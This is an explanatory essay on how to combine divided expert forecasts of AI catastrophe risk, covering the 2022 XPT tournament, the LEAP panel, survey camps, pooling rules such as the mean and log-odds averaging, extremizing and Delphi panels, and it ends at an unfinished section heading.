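# Aggregating expert judgments on AI risk when the experts are divided into camps

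## How far apart are experts on AI risk, and along what lines?

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking specialists for numerical judgments, usually probabilities, on questions that the available data cannot settle. Engineers have used it for nuclear reactor accidents of kinds that have not yet happened, and climate scientists have used it for the melting of ice sheets. Some researchers ask once, while others ask in rounds, as in the study of 272 experts on AI risks that MIT Sloan describes. Researchers pick the specialists, word the questions, collect the answers and, in most cases, combine them into one answer or one distribution, a step called aggregation.

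There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so estimates of the probability rely on expert judgment and depend heavily on which experts are asked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose figure is close to zero. People inside the AI companies are often nearer the middle. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, as Common Dreams reported. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for human extinction from AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

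Two groups in the same forecasting tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI at 3% and 0.38%. With roughly eight billion people alive, those probabilities imply expected losses of 240 million and about 30 million lives. A rule that seems worth its cost at 3% may not at 0.38%. Governments still want a single number because they need one to compare costs.

### The split of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Researchers pick experts for their knowledge of the subject, which they usually judge by publications or job. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts but are usually not specialists in the subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for people who finished in the top 2%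 for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who later did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Their record is mostly on short-term questions about geopolitics and economics, so it is unclear whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100.

Participants revised their forecasts over four stages and wrote out their reasons with a team. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. They could not check forecasts about 2100, so they rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. The definitions were narrow. "Extinction" meant that AI wipes out humanity or cuts it below 5,000 people, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

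Each group's median (middle) answer for 2100 was as follows.

| AI risk by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | about 6 |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

The superforecasters also put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. They gave extinction by AI before 2030 a one-in-a-million chance.

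A camp is a subgroup of respondents whose answers differ from the others' in the same direction across many questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were the more pessimistic side on the dangers in general, and most of all on AI in the long run. Four months of argument barely moved either side. The gap depended on the time horizon, as people who took AI risk very seriously made extreme forecasts for the distant future but unremarkable ones for the near future. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for confirming evidence once they were in less danger of an embarrassing result. A more mundane explanation is that people who expect trouble only from systems far stronger than those of 2022 have no reason to give unusual answers about 2024, whether or not they reason well.

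A follow-up survey tested how much of the disagreement was about timing. The organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the ratio between the two fell from about nine to six. When the organisers instead described the breakthrough as a year in which world output beats its previous record by more than 15%, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%. These ratios are rough, because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered and the follow-up did not define extinction as carefully as the tournament had. Agreement on when powerful AI arrives would apparently have closed some of the gap but left much of it.

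### Where the lines run in 2026

XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their answers are dated. Current forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute started in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts for it, seeking the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. On most questions, participants give a median along with lower and upper estimates, which show how uncertain each person is.

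Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers, while the public's differ from both. The table gives medians from Wave 8 (April to May 2026) and Wave 9 (May to June 2026), except in the last row, which gives plain percentages.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
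| Year when AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the other two from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the second row, the superforecasters expect faster progress than the experts do, the reverse of the panel's early waves. The two groups' dates for AGI hardly differ either. Wave 8 defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median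 superforecaster in 2047.

The two groups have also moved toward each other. Among participants who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale of technologies, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20. The gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 points to 0.17.

The agreement on harm does not show that the 2022 dispute is over. It concerns an event with a threshold of fifty deaths, while the dispute in the XPT was about the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, or of everyone. The experts are also different people, chosen in a different way, which may explain some of the convergence.

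In Wave 9, forecasts of the larger catastrophe differed strikingly depending on the assumed speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, supposing either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The figures were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% by 2030. The share of all global catastrophic risk that the median expert attributed to AI was roughly 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

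So changing the assumption about the speed of progress moved one panel's answer by a factor of five, about the same as the gap between the two XPT groups on catastrophe. Two people could accept both conditional figures and still disagree overall. For example, leaving out LEAP's middle scenario for simplicity, one person might think rapid progress is 10% likely and the other 60%. The first person's overall estimate would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, and the second's would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. They would disagree only about speed, and within a few years they would know who was right. But with conditional figures of 2% and 10%, disagreement about speed can separate the totals by at most a factor of five, which is less than the eightfold gap between the XPT groups on extinction.

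### Scatter or camps?

Group medians hide most of the disagreement. In one of the first LEAP questions, experts forecast the share of revenue from newly approved US drugs that AI-discovered drugs will earn in 2040. A quarter of them expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than a tenth. Across all questions on which participants could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers and 51% to differences between forecasters.

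The law of total variance divides the variation in a group's forecasts into variation within forecasters and variation between them. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the total equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual central estimates. Suppose four forecasters each have a standard deviation of 10 points around their own central estimate, so the variance within each is 100. If the central estimates are 10, 10, 30 and 30, each lies 10 points from the mean of 20, so the variance between forecasters is also 100 and half of the total variation is between people. If the central estimates are instead spread evenly, at 6.6, 15.5, 24.5 and 33.4, the variance between forecasters is again about 100 and the share is again about one half. The first group has two camps and the second does not, so LEAP's 51% is consistent with either pattern.

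The difference between random scatter and camps matters because averaging tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones. The average of *n* independent answers has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single answer, so the average of a hundred answers varies a tenth as much as one answer. But if the members of a camp all lean five points too high because they read the same books or trust the same model of the future, their average is also five points too high, however many members the camp has. We can often detect camps without knowing the truth, because in a divided panel a person's answer to one question is a good guide to whether that person will be high or low on the next, which it would not be under pure scatter.

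Experts in LEAP do not seem to divide by profession. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Field looked for divisions in beliefs instead. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, including that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that drives for self-preservation will emerge spontaneously in advanced systems. People who thought the catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to see AI as a tool that people can always turn off, a perspective Field calls "AI as controllable tool". Those with the contrasting perspective, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected self-preservation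 drives and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

This is some evidence of camps, but it is weaker than the two labels suggest. Field clustered the statements rather than the respondents, and statements can correlate just as well when respondents lie along a smooth line from calm to alarmed, with most in the middle, as when they form two groups. The threshold for linking two statements was also low, at a correlation of 0.25. The two sides also agree on some points. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

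### Four reasons for a split

Experts also differ in how familiar they are with AI safety concepts. Field found that 63% of his respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that staying in operation and gathering resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field takes this to mean that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible may be more likely to read about it. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that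 the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

If missing information were the main cause of the disagreement, supplying it should narrow the disagreement. Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random, three warnings and one ordinary news article, and opinions hardly changed. This is a weak test, because only 87 people got that far and a few minutes of reading are unlikely to change opinions formed over a career.

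People who hold the same beliefs can give different answers because they read the question differently. In the XPT, several teams argued that an AI would have great trouble hunting down all but 5,000 humans, given how many live in remote places. A forecaster who accepts this will give a very low probability of extinction but may still think it quite likely that humanity loses control of its future. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked about extinction together with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and half of its respondents answered 5% or more. The gap between that 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% therefore reflects both different opinions and different questions.

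The form of the answer also affects estimates. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the general public about extinction, the median was either 5% or one in 15 million, depending on how they presented the question. Those medians differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than any gap between experts and superforecasters. Even the careful question-writers at the Forecasting Research Institute reworded one published LEAP result after critics pointed out that participants had predicted a share of panellists, not a probability.

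In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London describes asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and reports that the existential threat was not the main worry for most of them. This does not contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something nearer and more certain.

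People who agree on every probability can still disagree because of their values. Two officials may both put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, but one may find that risk intolerable while the other accepts it for the sake of curing diseases. A majority of the national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. Such an answer depends on both the probability they estimate and the risk they would tolerate, and we can't work out either from the answer alone.

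Researchers also disagree about the pace of development. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so their results do not establish a trend. The results are also shares of researchers who hold a view, not estimates of risk, so averaging them amounts to counting votes.

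People who disagree about the probabilities may still have the same priorities. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their extinction estimates differed by a factor of eight.

Finally, a split may reflect who took part more than what the field thinks. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk from AI is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People may well join the movement because they have studied the risk, so this does not make the experts wrong, but it does mean that the "AI experts" in the 2022 table are not a random sample of people who know about AI. Field's safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship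 programme, which also funded his survey. There were apparently only seven of them, since every average he reports for the group is a multiple of one seventh.

In large surveys, too, the size of each camp depends on who is invited and who agrees to answer. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses for its 2023 survey and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but this check covered only traits the researchers could look up in advance. It could not detect people like Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined to answer because he thought they were framed from the point of view of people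 who already believe in the danger. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's median is too high by an unknown amount.

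## What does a simple average do with two camps?

When part of a field doesn't take part in a survey, how much this distorts the result depends on how the organisers combine the answers they get. The four commonly used rules give similar results when all the answers fall between 10% and 90%, but very different results when one camp's answers are close to zero.

### Four kinds of average

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if there is an even number of them. The trimmed mean is the mean of the answers left after the organisers drop a fixed number from the top and from the bottom.

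The geometric mean of odds is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* experts' odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1−*p*), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1/9 and 1% to odds of 1/99. The product of the two odds is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30. Converting the combined odds *o* back to a probability with *o*/(1+*o*) gives 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for the mean of the two probabilities. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, so forecasters also call this rule averaging log odds, or logarithmic pooling.

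Choosing among the mean, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric mean of odds requires a guess about what kind of mistakes people make. The mean treats a difference of one percentage point the same anywhere on the scale. The median makes sense if at least half of the respondents are near the truth and it does not matter how far off the others are. Trimming makes sense if the most extreme answers are mostly slips or misreadings. The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose members choose their small probabilities with care, because on the log-odds scale the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%.

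### Why averaging helps, and what shared errors do to it

Let θ be the true value, *s*ᵢ the answer of expert *i* and *c* the mean of all the answers. Each expert's error splits into two parts, *s*ᵢ − θ = (*s*ᵢ − *c*) + (*c* − θ). Squaring this and averaging over the experts removes the cross term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranged, what remains is

(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

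The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the experts minus the variance of their answers. If two experts answer 10 and 30 and the truth is 25, their squared errors are 225 and 25, which average 125. The variance of their answers is 100. Their mean is 20, and its squared error is 25, which equals 125 minus 100. Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the experts' average squared error.

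Raising the variance of a group's answers also changes their average error, since both depend on the same answers. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this point against some writers who have concluded from the result above that disagreement makes a group accurate. In its example with two forecasters, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the mean becomes more than forty times larger.

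A second formula, from lecture slides by the social scientist Scott Page, is more useful for the question of camps. It gives the expected squared error of a mean as *B*² + *V*/*n* + *C*(*n*−1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of experts, *B* is their average bias, *V* is the average variance of their answers and *C* is the average covariance, which measures how much two experts' errors move together. Only the middle term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose there is no bias, *V* is 100 and *C* is 50. A hundred experts then have an expected squared error of 50.5, about the same as two independent experts, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 50. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives ceilings of this kind on precision and finds that they tend to be remarkably low.

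Members of a camp hold nearly the same view, so a panel of 22 people in two camps has closer to two independent opinions than 22.

A simple average can still help when experts are split into two camps. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared a group's average with the judgment of one randomly chosen member and found that the average nearly always has the smaller expected error, even when members are biased and their errors are correlated. It also found that the best person to add is one whose errors tend to go in the opposite direction from everyone else's, which is a good reason to have both camps on a panel. But an average can beat a random member and still be less accurate than half the panel. Suppose the true risk is 20%, and half the panel answers 20% and the other half 0.12%. The mean is 10.1%, and its squared error is 99, half the experts' average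 of 198, but the experts who answered 20% made no error.

### Twenty-two experts

The table shows what the four rules give for 22 hypothetical experts as the split between the camps changes. Each expert answers either 20% or 0.12%, the medians of the opposing groups in a structured debate about AI risk. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and the two lowest answers.

| Experts at 20% and at 0.12% | Median | Mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds |
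|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 7 | 20% | 13.7% | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| 12 and 10 | 20% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 11 and 11 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 and 12 | 0.12% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| 7 and 15 | 0.12% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.65% |

When the camps are the same size, the geometric mean of their odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The simple average is 10.1%, so the same answers give 10.1% or 1.7% depending on the formula. Trimming makes little difference, because every answer belongs to one camp or the other and there are no outliers to cut.

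The median is the least stable of the four. With two camps, it falls in whichever camp has the majority, so replacing two people can move it from 20% to 0.12%, a factor of 167. Replacing one expert from the lower camp with one from the higher camp adds 0.9 percentage points to the mean and multiplies the geometric mean of the odds by 1.27. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the mean changes by a factor of two and the geometric mean of the odds by a factor of seven.

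Luck alone can produce such swings. If a field is split exactly in half and the organisers draw 22 people at random, only 17% of such panels would split 11 to 11. In the other 83%, the median would be either 20% or 0.12%, with equal probability. About 13% of all panels would split 15 to 7 or more unevenly. A larger panel reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't correct for a skewed invitation list or for sceptics who read the questions and decline.

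### The case for each rule

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary mean with a model in which one expert has taken all the available information into account and the others add nothing to it. If we have no idea which expert that is, the right probability is the mean. This model fits two camps with rival pictures of the future fairly well. If each camp is equally likely to have the right picture, the overall probability is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or 10.1%.

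That calculation weights each camp by its chance of being right, however, while the mean in the table weights it by headcount. With a 15 to 7 split, an official who adopts the mean of 13.7% in effect gives the higher camp a 68% chance of being right because it has 68% of the seats. That might be reasonable if each expert had reached the view independently. If the members of a camp learned it from one another, the headcount reflects who was invited more than which view is right.

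The same essay describes a consistency problem with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, and the three figures add up to 97.5%. Defenders of the rule rescale the results so that they add up to 100%, but then the answer for A depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. The simple average doesn't have this problem.

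The geometric rule handles small probabilities well when experts have good reason to give them. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing and gives it 0.04%, splitting the rest evenly between the other two. Another does the same for the second bed. Anyone who trusts both experts will be nearly sure the monster is under the third bed. The geometric rule gives that bed 94.6%, while the mean gives it 49.98%. The example reflects Bayes' rule, under which new evidence adds a fixed amount to a person's log odds, so averaging log odds averages the strength of people's evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, showed that under certain assumptions the geometric rule matches what a Bayesian would conclude on hearing the others' opinions. When everyone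 starts from the same prior, the mean can do this only in trivial cases.

Both rules can also be distorted by a single extreme answer, the mean by a very high one and the geometric rule by a very low one. A reply to the essay describes ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric rule gives about one in 20 million. In the 11-to-11 panel, if one member of the lower camp answers one in a billion instead of 0.12%, the mean stays at 10.1% but the geometric figure falls from 1.7% to 0.9%, and if that member answers zero, the geometric figure falls to zero.

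How best to combine the forecasts depends on why the camps disagree. If they have different evidence, averaging log odds is the better starting point, but if they hold rival models, it is better to start with a mean of the probabilities, using carefully chosen weights. The dispute over AI looks more like a disagreement between models. Participants in the 2022 tournament shared their reasons for four months and barely changed their forecasts, which is hard to explain if the gap came from facts that only one side had.

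### Pushing the average outward

A forecaster can also pool the answers and then extremize the result, which in most studies means moving it away from 50%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built an extremizing rule with one adjustable parameter. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, the rule beat several widely used alternatives. According to Neyman, doubling the average log odds (the same as squaring the pooled odds) worked well on the same data.

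Neyman explains the logic with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. An expert who sees one flip land heads should put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If two experts both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads in two flips, and the right answer is 3/4, which is higher than either expert's. Extremizing makes up for evidence that the experts hold separately, so the more their evidence overlaps, the less extremizing is needed.

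*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds a cause that comes from the probability scale. Someone whose true opinion is 2% can err much further upwards than downwards, so random error pushes the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this effect, and arguably the mean of the log odds does too. All three are still affected by the other problem, which is that each forecaster hedges because they don't know what the others know.

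When extremizing an average forecast, it is hard to choose both how far to push it and what to push it away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would lower it, but the forecasters have evidence that rain is likelier than usual, so it should be pushed up, away from 20%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) also defines extremizing relative to the base rate, and shows that when experts share much of their information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average.

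Extremizing a divided panel on AI risk seems to me hard to defend, because the result depends on the starting point and there is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe. If we double the distance in log odds between the starting point and the evenly split panel's 1.7%, a starting point of 50% gives 0.03%, which is below what even the lower camp believes, while a starting point of 1% gives 2.9%. These answers differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, and we can't determine which to use from the experts' own forecasts. The usual justification for extremizing doesn't apply either, since the members of a camp share much of their evidence and the two camps disagree about which way it points.

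### Which rule scores best

Researchers usually compare aggregation rules by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The evidence mostly favours averaging in log odds over the plain mean, especially after some correction. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's judgments for habitual over- or underconfidence and then averaged them in log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the median generally beat the mean in forecasting-tournament data with thirty forecasts per question.

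The choice of rule matters much less when there are no camps. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system forecast 1,610 questions ten times each. A single run scored 0.1182 on average, where lower is better. The mean of the ten scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the runs, whichever rule was used. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which also combines repeated runs of an AI system, proves that averaging cannot score worse than the typical run, but only for the mean. It acknowledges that its preference for the geometric rule, which averages log odds, rests on empirical results.

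None of this transfers easily to a panel on AI catastrophe, because these scores come from many questions with known answers. For one rare event, the scores are almost no help in judging which forecast was better. If the catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 10.1% earns a Brier score of 0.010 and a forecast of 1.7% earns 0.0003, so the lower forecast scores better whether or not it was the better estimate. Finding out which was better would take a long series of comparable events.

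### Publishing the whole distribution

Organisers could publish all the answers instead of choosing a rule to combine them. A reader who sees only the average of 10.1% will picture a panel of moderately worried people, but none of the 22 experts believes that figure. The spread also matters for decisions. If half the panel says 20% and half says 0.12%, research that shows which half is right would be very valuable, whereas there may be little to learn by waiting if everyone agrees on 10.1%.

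A distribution does not solve the recruitment problem, because the height of each hump still depends on how many experts from that camp are on the panel. The field appears to lean towards alarm in a chart of the 15-to-7 panel and away from it in a chart of the 7-to-15 panel. Whoever has to approve or reject a rule will also combine the two humps anyway, probably in their head and without saying how.

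It is better to publish the two camps' answers separately and leave the weight between them open. If *w* is the chance that the higher camp is right, the overall risk is *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12%. Suppose a safety rule is justified only if the risk is at least 3%. Solving for *w* gives 14.5%, so an official only has to judge whether the higher camp has more than about one chance in seven of being right. The experts' accuracy on seed questions, whose answers the researchers know or will soon know, could help set that weight, and the number of people in each camp is a poor substitute for it.

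## What do Delphi panels and structured debate achieve when experts stay divided?

Weighting the camps leaves the experts' answers unchanged. Organisers can also let experts revise their answers first, after seeing what the others think and why. If the camps then converged, the choice between a mean and a geometric mean would hardly matter. Organisers have tried this mainly with Delphi panels, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and with structured debates, in which experts argue directly with the other side.

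### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer wrote that they sought "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. But a panel can reach consensus on a wrong answer, and nobody could check the answer about the bombs.

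In a Delphi study, the organisers send every panel member the same questionnaire. The members answer privately and never learn who gave which answer. The organisers then summarise the answers, usually as a median and the two quartiles that mark off the lowest and highest quarters. Many also pass on written reasons. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* explains that some share every comment and others only those from people who rated an item unusually high or low. Each member sees this summary, often next to their own previous answer, and may revise that answer. After the last round the organisers report a statistic such as the median, so everyone's final opinion counts even if the panel still disagrees.

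Anonymity is meant to keep the most talkative or most senior person from steering the group. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that panellists don't have to compete for speaking time or fear being judged, and can change their minds when someone makes a good argument.

Organisers may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers stop changing, or when the panel reaches a consensus threshold. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) required the middle half of the answers to span no more than one point and the standard deviation to be at most 1.5. On a five-point scale, a panel can meet both conditions while a fifth of its members are three points away from the rest. If 80% answer 5 and 20% answer 2, the middle half of the answers are all 5 and the standard deviation is 1.2.

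The rules for feedback can also treat camps unequally. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi in which the organisers ask anyone whose estimate falls outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. Suppose 18 of 22 experts put a risk at 0.12% and four put it at 20%. Both quartiles are 0.12%, so the organisers ask only the four to defend or reconsider their estimates. If the panel splits 11 to 11, the quartiles are 0.12% and 20%, so nobody has to give reasons, even though reasons would be most useful in an evenly divided panel.

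### Are later rounds more accurate?

An organiser can average the first round's answers, so further rounds are only worthwhile if they produce a more accurate result than that average. Much of the evidence for Delphi compares it with free discussion instead. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting methods, cites Gene Rowe and George Wright's 2001 finding that Delphi groups forecast more accurately than groups using unstructured methods. But free discussion is a weak benchmark. In RAND's experience, groups that talked face to face usually did worse than the median of their members' separate estimates.

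*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which participants, mostly students from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities known to the researchers but not to them, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, ten graduate students worked in two groups, each answering half of twenty questions by discussion and the other half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion on 7. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

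In another experiment, twenty-three people answered twenty questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. The second median was closer to the truth than the first on eight questions, further away on four and no different on eight. The participants then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time, which improved the median on nine questions and worsened it on eight. Feedback seems to have helped a little and discussion hardly at all, although eight improvements against four could easily be luck.

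The larger sample, with 287 questions, is more convincing. Its second-round medians were more accurate overall than its first-round medians, but Dalkey notes that the difference was small. He also describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups using whatever method they liked were more accurate on two. That is a large advantage, but again only over unstructured methods.

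Some specialists have found this record too thin. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments. Rowe and Wright reviewed the later studies in 1999. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, reported that there were few validation studies and that these often didn't describe the conditions under which the panels worked, so it was hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy, or when.

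Extra rounds bring a small average gain, but they take time and cause some panellists to drop out, which can create the appearance of agreement. If 15 of 20 experts answer 4 and five answer 1, 75% of the panel agrees. If three of the five dissenters drop out before the last round, the figure rises to 88% without anyone having changed their mind.

### Information or conformity?

Feedback affects agreement much more than accuracy. In the RAND experiments, first-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand. In the second round they moved a long way towards the middle, though the range was still wide.

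This makes the final spread a poor guide to how much the panel knows. In the first round, the average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread, although the correlation for individual questions was only 0.26. Feedback shrinks the spread a lot but the error only a little, so anyone who reads a narrow final range as a sign of certainty will be overconfident.

Moving towards the median does not in itself make the median more accurate. Suppose four people answer 30, 40, 90 and 110, and the truth is 100. Their median is 65. If all four move halfway towards it, their answers become 47.5, 52.5, 77.5 and 87.5, so the range halves but the median stays at 65. If the two people nearest the truth keep their answers and only the other two move halfway, the median rises to 71.25. Feedback about the median improves a group's answer when the people who know less move more than the people who know more.

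At RAND, Dalkey found that how much people changed their answers depended on how far they had been from both the group's median and the truth. If they had merely been following the group, only their distance from the median would have mattered. Presumably those with better information were more confident and kept their answers.

Delphi feedback is less promising for AI risk. A student who once read something about African telephone networks has good reason to be more confident than one who is guessing. On AI catastrophe, both camps are confident, and neither camp's confidence is known to go with accuracy. If the more stubborn camp is wrong, extra rounds will make the panel's answer worse. Feedback also cannot expose an error that everyone shares. The errors in the RAND data were larger than random scatter around the truth would have produced, so people were converging on medians that were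 often inaccurate.

Telling panellists that they agree can also make them agree more. *Consensus on Integrated Care for Older People Among Dutch Experts* cites evidence that reporting how far a panel agrees affects how far it agrees afterwards. This could be deference or sensible learning, since a well-informed colleague's opinion is evidence. Seeing reasons as well as numbers helps panellists judge whether the others know something they don't. But the only direct test is whether the people who changed their judgments ended up nearer the truth, and organisers can check that only on questions whose answers are now known.

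### The 2026 panel of 272 AI experts

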